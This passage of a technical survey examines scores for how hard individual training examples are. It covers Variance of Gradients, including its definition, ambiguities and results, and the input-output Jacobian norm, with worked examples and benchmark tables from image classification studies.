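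In the arithmetic experiments, an example was most useful when the model was about to learn it. Wang and colleagues took some examples that the model had not learned by the end of an earlier run and replaced their answers with random wrong ones. The model's progress hardly changed, so it had not yet been learning anything from those examples. Giving more weight to examples the model was about to learn made it reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. On natural text, where a document mixes tokens with very different learning times, a similar adjustment sped up the fall in validation loss by only 11%.

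## Variance of Gradients

Variance of Gradients (VoG) measures how much the input gradient changes during training, whereas learning speed uses only the network's answers. Agarwal and colleagues posted the score in 2020 and published it in 2022 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. A saliency map normally describes one prediction of a finished network, but they compute a map of the same image at several checkpoints and give the image a high score if the maps differ a lot.

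### Computing the score

Agarwal and colleagues start with one image and one checkpoint $t$, and compute the gradient of a single logit with respect to the input. They use the logit of the labelled class or, if there is no label, of the class that the network predicts. They then average the gradient over the red, green and blue channels at each pixel, which gives a 32 × 32 grid $S_t$.

With $K$ checkpoints there are $K$ such grids. Their mean $\mu$ and their variance $V$ are grids of the same size, with one entry per pixel:

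$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} S_t, \qquad V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_t-\mu)^2$$

Averaging $V$ over the $N$ pixels gives the image's raw score $v$. The last step compares the image with others of its class. If the raw scores in class $c$ have mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$, then

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i, \qquad \text{VoG} = \frac{v - m_c}{s_c}$$

Suppose birds have a mean raw score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and ships have a mean of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A bird with a raw score of 0.25 then has a VoG of 1, and a ship with a raw score of 0.15 has a VoG of 2.5. The ship counts as harder, although its raw score is lower, because that score is more standard deviations above its class mean.

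VoG averages the gradient over the colour channels, which loses some information. The average is a third of the logit's slope when all three channels of a pixel brighten equally. If the red, green and blue slopes are 1, −1 and 0, the average is zero, and it stays zero if they change to 3, −3 and 0. VoG therefore misses changes in how the network uses the contrast between red and green at that pixel.

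The use of variance comes from research on saliency maps. SmoothGrad cleans up these maps by averaging gradients over many noisy copies of an image. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients instead, and earlier work had found that this gave better estimates of which pixels matter. Agarwal and colleagues cite that result as their reason for using the variance, but they compute it over checkpoints of the network rather than noisy copies of the image. The analogy is loose, since VarGrad measures how one network's gradients vary around an image, while VoG measures how the gradients for the image itself vary during training.

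VoG takes little compute because it differentiates only one logit per image at each checkpoint. Differentiating all the logits would take ten backward passes per image and checkpoint on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. Agarwal and colleagues stored 32 checkpoints of their ImageNet network but found the ranking very stable with as few as three. With three checkpoints, VoG needs three extra passes over the data and no additional training, whereas the published C-scores required training thousands of networks.

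*Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) adapts the score to text by differentiating the logit with respect to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, and averaging the variance over them. It keeps the class normalisation, although a version that normalises over the whole dataset was available.

### Ambiguities in the definition

The formula that Agarwal and colleagues print for the per-pixel variance differs from the one above:

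$$\text{VoG}_p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}}\,\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_t-\mu)^2$$

The square root covers only $1/K$, so the formula as written equals the variance multiplied by $\sqrt{K}$. This factor is the same for every image, so the class normalisation removes it and the scores are exactly the same as those from the variance.

The other possibility is that the root should cover the whole expression, which would make it a standard deviation. This can change the ranking, because the average over pixels is taken after the root. For example, suppose image P has two pixels with variances 1 and 0, and image Q has two pixels with variance 0.36 each. The average variance is 0.50 for P and 0.36 for Q, so P is harder. The standard deviations are 1 and 0 for P and 0.6 and 0.6 for Q, which average to 0.5 and 0.6, so Q is harder. Compared with the variance, the standard deviation gives more weight to small changes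 spread over many pixels and less to a large change in a few.

The score's name and the surrounding text suggest the variance. *Human not in the loop* (2023), which uses VoG to order a network's training examples, also describes it as a pixel-wise variance. The README for Agarwal and colleagues' released code does not give the formula, so anyone comparing new VoG scores with published ones should check the line of the script that computes the score.

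A second ambiguity is whether the class-normalised scores are signed or absolute. According to the README, the script for the smallest experiment can produce raw scores, class-normalised scores or "absolute class normalized scores". A class-normalised score is negative for every image below its class average, so the lowest scores in a dataset should be well below zero. But the 25 lowest-ranked ImageNet test images shown by Agarwal and colleagues have scores from 0.0000 to 0.0006. Absolute values would explain this. If the normalised scores of the 50,000 test images roughly follow a bell curve, the 25 smallest absolute values should all lie below about 0.0006.

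If so, the "lowest VoG" images in that display are those whose VoG is closest to their class average, and the images whose gradients changed least are further up the ranking. The top of the ranking would hardly change, because a raw score can't fall below zero but can be many standard deviations above the mean. This is an inference from the printed numbers, and the other experiments may have used a different version. But someone looking for the easiest images should avoid the absolute value.

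### The length of the gradient can stay constant

Some later papers describe VoG as something simpler than it is. *Anatomy of a failure*, from 2026, lists it as "Variance of gradient magnitudes across training". The magnitude, or norm, of a gradient is its length, a single number per checkpoint. VoG never computes that length. It takes the variance at each pixel separately and averages afterwards, so it also responds when the gradient changes direction. An example with two pixels and three checkpoints shows that the two quantities can rank images in opposite orders:

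| Image | Input gradient at the three checkpoints | Norms | Variance of the norm | Mean pixel variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| B | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

For image A, the gradient at the first pixel takes the values 1, 0 and −1, with mean 0 and variance 2/3. At the second pixel it takes the values 0, 1 and 0, with mean 1/3 and variance 2/9. The average variance is 4/9, or 0.44. For image B, only the gradient at the first pixel varies, with variance 2/3, so the average is 1/3, or 0.33. A is therefore harder by the raw VoG score, and also by the average standard deviation (0.64 against 0.41), but B is harder by the variance of the norm.

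The network's use of image A changes completely. Brightening the first pixel raises the logit at the first checkpoint but lowers it at the third. The network uses image B the same way throughout, but more strongly over time. A score that doesn't reflect the change in A isn't measuring how much the network's use of an image changes, though the two may often be correlated on real photographs.

The norm of the input gradient can also serve as a difficulty score. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) ranks CIFAR-10 images by their average input gradient norm, with low values counting as easy. When the network's last internal layer is projected onto a plane, the 10,000 images with the lowest norms form a core around the centre of each class, and the 10,000 with the highest norms are at the fringes. In the two-pixel example, the average norm is 1 for A and 2 for B, so this score also ranks B as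 harder. It measures how sensitive the network is, whereas VoG measures how much the sensitivity changes. The two are related, since a gradient that is close to zero at every checkpoint can't vary much.

### Does the argument from training updates hold?

The motivation for VoG is that hard examples dominate the training updates for longer than easy ones. Agarwal and colleagues add in their code notes that updates for easy examples should stabilise early and stay within a narrow range.

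The chain rule shows what these updates, which follow parameter gradients, have in common with the input gradients in VoG. Suppose the first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $u = Wx$, and let $\delta_k$ be the slopes of logit $k$ with respect to $u$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} = W^\top \delta_c, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \Big(\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\delta_k\Big)\,x^\top$$

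where $L$ is the loss and $p_k - y_k$ is the entry for class $k$ in the error vector (softmax probabilities minus the label). Both gradients contain the slopes $\delta$, so a change in how the later layers respond to the image can show up in both.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights contains the errors $p_k - y_k$, which almost vanish once the network gives the labelled class a probability close to 1. From then on, the image hardly affects the weights. The gradient of the logit with respect to the input doesn't contain these errors, so it need not shrink when the network has fitted the image, and it keeps changing as long as other images change the weights.

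One can also ask what makes the input gradient of $x$ change. As with the loss, one update changes the grid $S(x)$ by approximately a sum over the images $x'$ in the minibatch, each with its parameter gradient $g(x')$:

$$\Delta S(x) \approx -\eta \sum_{x'} \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial \theta}\, g(x')$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The image's own parameter gradient $g(x)$ appears in this sum once per epoch, next to those of 49,999 other CIFAR-10 images. A hard image with a persistently large parameter gradient will therefore have a strongly varying input gradient only if its own term, or those of similar images, outweigh the rest. For the loss, the match between learning speed and the C-score suggested that the other images do most of the work. The same may be true here, and then VoG would measure how much training on everything else disturbs the network's response to this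 image.

The link fails completely in a linear classifier. Its logit for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot x$, so the input gradient is $w_c$ for every image. Hard images still have larger parameter gradients, but every image in a class has the same raw VoG, and the class-normalised score is undefined (0/0). In a deeper network, VoG can differ between images of the same class only because of the nonlinear steps between the layers.

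An image can also have a high VoG without being difficult. Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so training can keep increasing the logits of images that the network already gets right. If all the logits double, so do the input gradients. Image B in the table above behaves like this. Its raw score is three quarters of image A's, although its predicted class might never have changed.

VoG may still be a good score. The argument from updates describes one of several possible causes of high VoG, and the experiments compare VoG with other signs of difficulty, not with parameter gradients. Support for the score has to come from those comparisons.

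### Two clusters of points

Agarwal and colleagues start with a problem in which difficulty is easy to see. They draw two round clusters of points in a plane, one for each class, and train a network with ten hidden neurons on 90% of the points for 15 epochs. The network classifies every test point correctly. The most difficult points are those closest to the boundary between the classes, and these receive the highest VoG scores.

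The paper calls this network linear, but a strictly linear one would give all points of a class the same score, so the hidden neurons must have been nonlinear. If they were rectified linear units, which output zero until their input becomes positive, the input gradient at a point would depend, at each checkpoint, only on which neurons are switched on there. Two points of the same class that switch on the same neurons at every checkpoint would then have identical raw scores. A network that has to separate two clusters is likely to have many neurons that switch on somewhere between them, so the gradient would change most often for the points near the boundary. This would explain the result whether or not those points dominated the updates.

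The test is also easy to pass. Distance to the boundary roughly corresponds to the gap between the two logits, so the final network's softmax confidence would probably have ranked the points just as well without needing checkpoints.

### Error rates on photographs

In the main experiments, Agarwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They ranked the test images by VoG and split the ranking into tenths. The error rate rose with VoG on all three datasets and was highest in the top tenth.

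| Dataset | Overall test error | Approximate range of the error axis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 10–20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.1% | 30–40% |
| ImageNet | 23.3% | 22–27% |

The trend is consistent but modest. On ImageNet, the tenth of images with the highest scores has an error rate of about 27%, compared with about 23% for a random sample. On CIFAR-10, the average error rate over the ten groups has to be 10.4%, so most of the groups must be near the bottom of the plotted range.

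The extremes of the ranking are more informative. Agarwal and colleagues show the true and predicted labels of the 25 ImageNet test images with the highest VoG and the 25 with the lowest. The network misclassified 15 of the first group, including a bee as a paintbrush and a plate as a wok. It misclassified only three of the second group, all with similar labels: a dining table as a tray, a bathtub as a tub and a cassette as a cassette player. Fifty images are a small sample, but an auditor would check the images with the highest VoG first.

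Low-VoG images tend to have plain, often white backgrounds with the object in the centre. High-VoG images have cluttered backgrounds, and many show the object from above, from the side, in extreme close-up, partly hidden or heavily blurred. Agarwal and colleagues also report that images with randomly changed labels have higher VoG scores on average.

VoG can rank new images that nobody has labelled, because its gradients can come from the logit of the predicted class instead of the true one. On ImageNet, the tenth of images with the highest VoG computed this way still had a higher error rate than the tenth with the lowest. Learning speed can't rank unlabelled images, because it needs a correct answer to compare with.

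Average raw VoG, before class normalisation, tends to be higher for classes that the network misclassifies more often. Agarwal and colleagues measured the correlation between a class's average raw score and its error rate on the two CIFAR test sets. It was 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100, which they describe as positive but weak. The CIFAR-10 estimate is much less certain because it rests on only ten classes, compared with a hundred for CIFAR-100. Standard 95% intervals run from about 0.03 to 0.91 for CIFAR-10 and from about 0.45 to 0.71 for CIFAR-100. Class normalisation removes these differences between classes, so the raw scores are the useful ones for a dataset owner who wants to know which classes are hard.

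### High VoG means easy at first

The meaning of a VoG score depends on when in training the checkpoints are taken. Agarwal and colleagues computed VoG separately for the first three epochs and the last three. After the first three epochs, test accuracy was 44.65% on CIFAR-10, 14.16% on CIFAR-100 and 51.87% on ImageNet. Images with high VoG had lower error rates than the others when the score came from the early checkpoints, but higher error rates when it came from the late ones.

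"Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients" explains the change in which examples have high VoG by saying that easy examples drive the updates at first and hard ones later. The input gradient suggests a more direct explanation. A network with random weights responds to an image's pixels in an arbitrary way, and this response has to change when the network learns to recognise the image. In the first epochs, VoG is therefore high for the images the network is learning and low for those it hasn't begun to learn. By the end of training, the response to easy images has largely settled, and the remaining changes concern the hard ones. VoG would then be high for whichever images the network is learning at the time, which would make it closely related to learning speed. Measuring both at each stage of the same run would test this.

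Some details fit less well. Agarwal and colleagues report that on the two CIFAR datasets, the reversal appeared only when they lowered the early-stage step size to 0.001. Their normal schedule starts at 0.1. Large steps may take a network through the early phase before the first checkpoints are saved. If so, "the first three epochs" is not the same stage of training in every recipe. In the two-cluster problem, the notes to the code describe a plot made with checkpoints from the first five of the 15 epochs, in which the hard points already have the high scores.

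The result for apples in CIFAR-100 is also puzzling. With early checkpoints, the apples with the lowest VoG were disproportionately red, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on colour at first. But if it does, red apples should be among the easy ones and so should have high early VoG. Perhaps the network learned them so fast that its response to them had already settled.

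Agarwal and colleagues advise using checkpoints from the end of training to find atypical images. The three ImageNet checkpoints they released for this purpose come from steps 30,024, 31,275 and 32,000 of a 32,000-step run. Late checkpoints seem to separate the images better than the full set does. On ImageNet, the error axis runs from 15% to 27.5% with the last three epochs, compared with 22% to 27% with all checkpoints. This would make sense if the early checkpoints add some variance that has the opposite relationship to error.

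Software and later studies don't always follow the advice. Users of datagnosis, a Python library of difficulty scores, can compute VoG from early, middle, late or complete training (the default). The function that reports whether high or low scores mean "hard" gives the same answer for every stage, so a user who picks the early stage could end up with the easiest images labelled as the hardest.

*Anatomy of a failure* counts high VoG as hard, and uses ten checkpoints from a run of only 1,000 updates, or between nine and ten epochs. If the reversal occurs in that network, about a third of the checkpoints could come from the phase in which high VoG marks easy images. A study with so short a run would do better to first check whether high VoG marks hard or easy images, by comparing the error rates of held-out images with high and low VoG.

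### Images from outside the training data

An out-of-distribution image comes from a different kind of data than the network trained on, such as a photograph of a street shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. Networks often classify such images with high confidence, so a score that flags them would be useful. These tests use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. AUROC is 50% for a score no better than chance and 100% for a perfect score.

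Agarwal and colleagues first compared VoG with nine other methods on MNIST-C, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. VoG came third, with an average AUROC of 85.4%. The best method, which combines an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with a generative adversarial network, reached 95.9%, and a plain autoencoder reached 89.9%. The fourth-best method, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the data, reached 80.6%.

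Agarwal and colleagues note that the two better methods require training an additional model and don't scale easily to large datasets, while VoG uses existing checkpoints. VoG's results also varied less across the corruptions than the plain autoencoder's, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points compared with 18.5. Still, VoG's error (the gap to 100%) is more than three times that of the best method, and this dataset is small enough that anyone could train the extra model.

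The second test has a cheaper rival. Softmax confidence in the predicted class, taken from the finished network, is a standard baseline for this task, and low confidence marks an image as foreign. Agarwal and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested them on five sets of foreign images. Each cell gives the AUROC of VoG and then of softmax confidence:

| Foreign images | Wide ResNet | ResNet-18 | DenseNet |
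|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.0 / 80.9 | 87.6 / 86.8 | 93.1 / 91.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.2 / 78.1 | 85.1 / 92.7 | 88.2 / 95.8 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 93.3 / 87.8 | 92.3 / 85.5 | 92.5 / 92.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 92.8 / 88.4 | 91.6 / 84.7 | 90.6 / 91.3 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 93.5 / 90.4 | 92.3 / 84.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Average lead of VoG | +6.2 | +3.0 | −1.4 |

VoG beats softmax confidence in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and its average lead is 2.6 points. The lead is largest for Wide ResNet, where softmax confidence does worst, and turns negative for DenseNet, where softmax confidence does best. VoG's own average stays between 89.8% and 91.5% across the three networks, so most of the difference comes from the baseline. VoG also loses by 7.6 points on pure noise with two of the three networks, although noise should be the easiest kind of foreign image to detect.

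The weakest result comes from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It contains images that classifiers confidently assign to one of those classes, so softmax confidence can be expected to do badly on them. Agarwal and colleagues found 30% of these images in the top quarter of the VoG ranking and 24% in the bottom quarter. An auditor who inspected a random quarter would find 25%.

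## The input-output Jacobian norm

The Jacobian norm combines the input gradients of all the outputs at a single checkpoint, whereas VoG uses the input gradients of one logit at several checkpoints. Computing the norm requires no label. One might expect it to be high for images near the boundary between two classes, which are often hard. How well it measures difficulty depends mostly on whether the outputs are logits or probabilities.

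### The matrix and its size

The Jacobian matrix $J$ of a network at an image $x$ has a row for each output $f_k$ and a column for each input number $x_i$:

$$J_{ki} = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{k,i} J_{ki}^2}$$

For CIFAR-10, the Jacobian $J$ has 10 rows and 3,072 columns, and each row is the gradient of one class's output with respect to the input. The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a network with two outputs and two input pixels, if the rows are (1, 2) and (0, 1), the squared norm is 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6 and the norm is about 2.45.

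The squared norm gives the average effect of small random noise. Suppose someone adds independent noise $\epsilon_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel, small enough for the network to respond linearly. Output $k$ then changes by $\sum_i J_{ki}\epsilon_i$. Squaring this sum produces products of the noise in pairs of pixels. For two different pixels the product averages zero, and for a pixel paired with itself it averages $\sigma^2$, so only the squared entries remain:

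$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)\|^2 \approx \sigma^2\sum_{k,i}J_{ki}^2 = \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$$

In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes the two outputs by an expected squared distance of 0.0001 × 6 = 0.0006. For this reason, Novak, Bahri and colleagues use the norm to measure average-case sensitivity in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018).

Other studies use the spectral norm, the largest output change that an input change of length 1 can cause. It is 2.41 in the example. With ten outputs, the Frobenius norm is between 1 and 3.2 times the spectral norm, so the two have a similar scale. Random noise of length 1 spreads over all 3,072 inputs and typically moves the outputs by only a 55th of the Frobenius norm, while the worst change of the same length moves them by at least about a third of it. Trained networks are sensitive in very few directions.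 *Neural Expansion* (2026) finds that, for a typical CIFAR-10 network, only 10 to 15 independent directions of image change noticeably affect the last internal layer.

### Estimating the norm

Computing the Jacobian norm exactly takes one backward pass per class for each image. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimate that doing this for all of ImageNet at one checkpoint takes almost as much compute as an entire training run. It could take more, since 1.28 million images times 1,000 classes is 1.28 billion backward passes, compared with 115 million in 90 epochs of training. Processing many classes of one image together saves some of this compute.

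Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid the pass per class with random projections. They draw a random vector $\hat v$ of length 1 with one entry per class, form the weighted sum of the logits $\hat v\cdot z$, and differentiate that single number with respect to the pixels. One backward pass gives $\hat vJ$. A random direction captures on average a fraction $1/C$ of the squared norm, where $C$ is the number of classes, so

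$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat v}\,\|\hat v J\|^2$$

In the two-output example, $\hat v=(1,0)$ picks out the row (1, 2) and gives an estimate of 2 × 5 = 10. With $\hat v=(0,1)$ the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. The average of the two is the true value, 6, but each estimate alone is far off. (The sampled version of the formula in the paper omits the factor $C$, although the algorithm includes it. A ranking of images would be the same either way.)

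Hoffman and colleagues designed the estimate for training, adding the squared norm to the loss to make networks more robust. With one projection per image, this took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on MNIST, and at most about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The estimation errors for different images largely cancel within a minibatch.

A difficulty score for a single image has no minibatch to average over. Hoffman and colleagues show that the variance of one estimate, relative to the square of the true value, can be as large as

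$$2\,\frac{C-1}{C+2}$$

which is 1.5 for ten classes. The standard deviation can therefore reach 122% of the squared norm. The worst case occurs when the input gradients of all the classes are parallel. Averaging 100 projections would reduce the error to at most 12%, but the exact answer takes only ten backward passes on CIFAR-10. Random projections make more sense for ImageNet, where 100 of them give an error of at most 14% for a tenth of the exact cost.

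The squared norm can also be estimated from forward passes alone. Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019), in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, feed the network two copies of an image with different noise and square the distance between the outputs. Dividing by $2\sigma^2$ gives an estimate that is correct on average for small noise. For one image, it is about as noisy as an estimate from a single projection, with a relative standard deviation of up to 141%. Luo and colleagues penalise this quantity during training because they expect an image with a wrong label to lie near a decision boundary or in the wrong cluster, where the network's predictions vary more.

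### Logits or probabilities

Hoffman and colleagues differentiate the logits, while Novak and colleagues differentiate the softmax probabilities. The two Jacobians differ by a matrix that depends only on the probabilities, given for instance in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026):

$$J_{\text{softmax}} = \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right) J_{\text{logit}}$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two classes at 0.5 each, the matrix in brackets has entries of ±0.25. For a confident prediction, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entries are ±0.0099, so the same logit Jacobian gives a softmax Jacobian about 25 times smaller. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities never move more than half as far as the logits, so the norm of the softmax Jacobian is at most half that of the logit Jacobian.

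The two norms can move in opposite directions. The bird photograph in the first section had logits of 4 for "bird", 2 for "airplane" and 0 for the rest. If training doubles all the logits, the logit Jacobian doubles too. But the probability of "bird" rises from 0.78 to 0.98 and becomes roughly a quarter as sensitive to the pixels as before.

Logit Jacobians tend to grow during training. Khromov and Singh tracked the largest spectral norm over the training examples of MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. By the end of training it had grown 63-fold in a network with 256 hidden neurons and 40-fold in one with 65,536. Applying softmax to the outputs made the norm much smaller, and Adam produced much larger norms than SGD. A logit norm is therefore hard to interpret without others from the same network at the same checkpoint.

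Results from Hoffman and colleagues show how loosely the logit norm is tied to accuracy. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different regularisers, methods meant to prevent overfitting:

| Regulariser | Test accuracy | Logit Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 75.4% | 4.0 |

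The most accurate network has the largest norm. The penalty reduced the norm by a factor of about 30 and changed accuracy by 1.4 points. Novak and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in their experiments, the logit norm predicted test performance less well than the softmax norm, which they used throughout.

The softmax norm is unusually easy to compute for a language model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) derives an exact formula for the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to the hidden state, the internal vector that the model turns into those probabilities. The formula needs only the probabilities and the output weights. However, it describes sensitivity to the hidden state rather than to the input text.

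### Average norm and generalisation

Novak and colleagues wanted to know why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new images. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, on the central 24 × 24 pixels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The networks had 2 to 65 layers of 1 to 65,536 neurons and differed in optimiser, step size, starting weights and type of neuron. They trained some on random labels. They compared only the networks that fitted the training set completely or almost completely, about two thousand per dataset.

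These networks all had nearly perfect training accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy was essentially the test error. Networks with a lower softmax Jacobian norm, averaged over the test images, had smaller gaps. Novak and colleagues found the same in a smaller experiment on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs.

They also compared pairs of networks that shared every setting except one. The network trained on random labels had a higher average norm and a larger generalization gap than the one trained on true labels. Training without shifted and flipped copies of the images had the same two effects, and so did computing each update from the full training set instead of a minibatch. The result for random labels makes sense because a network that must give different answers to similar images needs outputs that change steeply between them.

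But wrong labels do not always raise the norm. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The largest Jacobian norm of the logits rose with the share of shuffled labels while the network could still memorise them, then fell. A network too small to memorise random labels does best by giving every image the same output, which makes its Jacobian zero. A high norm is therefore a sign that the network has memorised wrong labels, but labels can also be wrong when the norm is low.

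Novak and colleagues also measured the norm along closed paths through the space of possible images. In 20-layer networks trained on MNIST, the norm dropped sharply wherever the path passed a training digit and stayed level along random paths. Part of this drop probably reflects confidence, because softmax shrinks the Jacobian when the network is nearly certain, as it is about its training digits. But the paths also crossed fewer boundaries between the networks' linear regions near the training digits. Softmax doesn't affect that count, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

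These results are averages over many images in fully connected networks. The average norm can correlate with test error across networks even if the norm can't be used to tell hard images from easy ones.

### Individual test images

Novak and colleagues therefore also tested single images. For each of the four datasets, they picked five networks at random from those that had fitted the training set, and plotted the Jacobian norm at each of 1,000 test images against the cross-entropy loss on that image.

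The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. As the loss increased, the norm first rose and then, for many images, fell. Networks trained with a squared-error loss showed a similar but noisier pattern. Novak and colleagues call the norm promising for estimating confidence and for active learning, in which a model selects which images people should label next.

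The shape of the plot follows from the softmax function. Let $p$ be the probability of the labelled class $y$, and let $g_k$ be the input gradient of logit $k$. Differentiating the softmax gives the row of the Jacobian that belongs to the labelled class:

$$\nabla p = p\Big(g_y - \sum_k p_k\, g_k\Big) = p(1-p)\Big(g_y - \sum_{k\neq y}\frac{p_k}{1-p}\,g_k\Big)$$

The last bracket is the gradient of the labelled logit minus a weighted average of the other logits' gradients. If $D$ is its length, the row has length exactly $p(1-p)\,D$.

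| Probability of the labelled class | Cross-entropy loss | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0099 |

If $D$ is about the same for all images, an image whose true label gets almost zero probability has about the same true-class norm as one that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence.

Novak and colleagues derive this result slightly differently, using two assumptions about $D$. They assume that the logits' input gradients have about the same length across all classes and images, and they support this with the theory of infinitely wide networks. They also drop the products $g_j\cdot g_k$ for different logits without mentioning it, which amounts to assuming that the gradients are at right angles. With ten classes, $D$ is then between 1.05 and 1.41 times the length of one gradient.

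Neither assumption has to hold. If the labelled class and its main rival have opposite gradients, $D$ is twice the length of one gradient, and if their gradients are nearly equal, $D$ is close to zero. But the assumptions affect only $D$, and the factor $p(1-p)$ is exact. In a confident network that factor varies over several orders of magnitude, so it will usually determine the overall pattern. Novak and colleagues checked their bounds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for one network and found that the true-class norm followed the loss closely.

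### Confident mistakes

The true-class norm needs the label. The full norm combines the rows of all the classes and does not, so it cannot depend on whether the prediction is right. The table gives some examples for ten classes, assuming logit gradients of length 1 at right angles to one another:

| Network's output | Label | Loss | True-class norm | Full norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird 0.99, the rest shared evenly | bird | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
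| bird 0.99, the rest shared evenly | airplane | 6.80 | 0.0016 | 0.011 |
| bird 0.5, airplane 0.5 | bird | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 for every class | bird | 2.30 | 0.095 | 0.30 |

The full norm is the same in the first and second rows, even though the network makes a very bad mistake in the second. The full norm is largest when the network gives two classes similar probabilities.

Novak and colleagues' formula for the full norm doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the probability not given to the labelled class spreads evenly over the other classes. For an image with a high loss, this describes a network that gives the label almost no probability and treats the other classes as equally likely, and the formula levels off at about 0.31 in the units of the table. A network that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class has a much smaller norm. Their lower bound, based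 on the true-class row, falls towards zero. Misclassified images can lie anywhere between the two curves, which accounts for the wide spread in the plots.

The softmax norm therefore mostly measures uncertainty. Misclassified images have the highest norms because uncertain predictions are often wrong. An auditor looking for mislabelled photographs would want confident mistakes ranked near the top, but this score ranks them near the bottom. The network's softmax confidence in its predicted class has the same problem and needs no backward pass. Any advantage of the norm must come from differences in $D$, and Novak and colleagues did not compare the norm with confidence.

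The score also adds little on training images that the network has already fitted. When $p$ is close to 1, both $p(1-p)$ and the loss are approximately $1-p$, so the true-class norm ranks the images by their loss, apart from differences in $D$.

### A correlation of 0.03

Khromov and Singh also looked at individual images, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Misclassified images had high norms more often than correctly classified ones, as in Novak and colleagues' plots, but the correlation between the norm and the loss was only 0.03.

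Khromov and Singh's correlation of 0.03 doesn't contradict Novak and colleagues' result. Khromov and Singh used the spectral norm of the logit Jacobian, which lacks the factor $p(1-p)$ that links the softmax norm to the loss. A correlation coefficient would also have missed much of the relationship in Novak and colleagues' data, because the correlation can be near zero for a curve that rises and then falls. The 0.03 is still evidence against using the logit norm to rank images by loss, but it comes from one network, in a side experiment meant to test whether misclassified images alone would suffice for finding the largest norm in a dataset.

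The logit norm probably does poorly because it leaves out how far ahead the winning class is. *Neural Expansion* makes the connection precise. Let the margin be the labelled class's logit minus the highest other logit. If the network is close to linear, the distance one can move from the image in a given direction before the predicted class changes is at least

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\|J d\|_1}$$

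where $d$ is the direction, as a vector of length 1, and $\|Jd\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes of all the logits per unit of distance. With a margin of 10 and a sensitivity of 5, the prediction is safe for a distance of at least 2. With a margin of 1 and a sensitivity of 1, the guaranteed distance is only 1, although the network is five times less sensitive there. Training with cross-entropy loss tends to raise margins and logit gradients together, so a large norm often goes with a large margin.

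In simple problems, the norm is largest near the decision boundary. Khromov and Singh found this in a network trained on three overlapping clusters of points in a plane. The norm seems to be a much weaker guide to the boundary for photographs, which have thousands of input dimensions. Khromov and Singh also found that in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a few images have far larger norms than the rest. This casts some doubt on Novak and colleagues' assumption that all logit gradients have similar lengths.

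### Per-image norms in recent training methods

Work that ranks training images by their Jacobian norm is hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. *Anatomy of a failure* uses established hardness scores, including learning speed, forgetting, VoG, the average margin over training and an image's distance from the nearest class centre. Recent papers that compute the norm at each training example mostly do so to control it.

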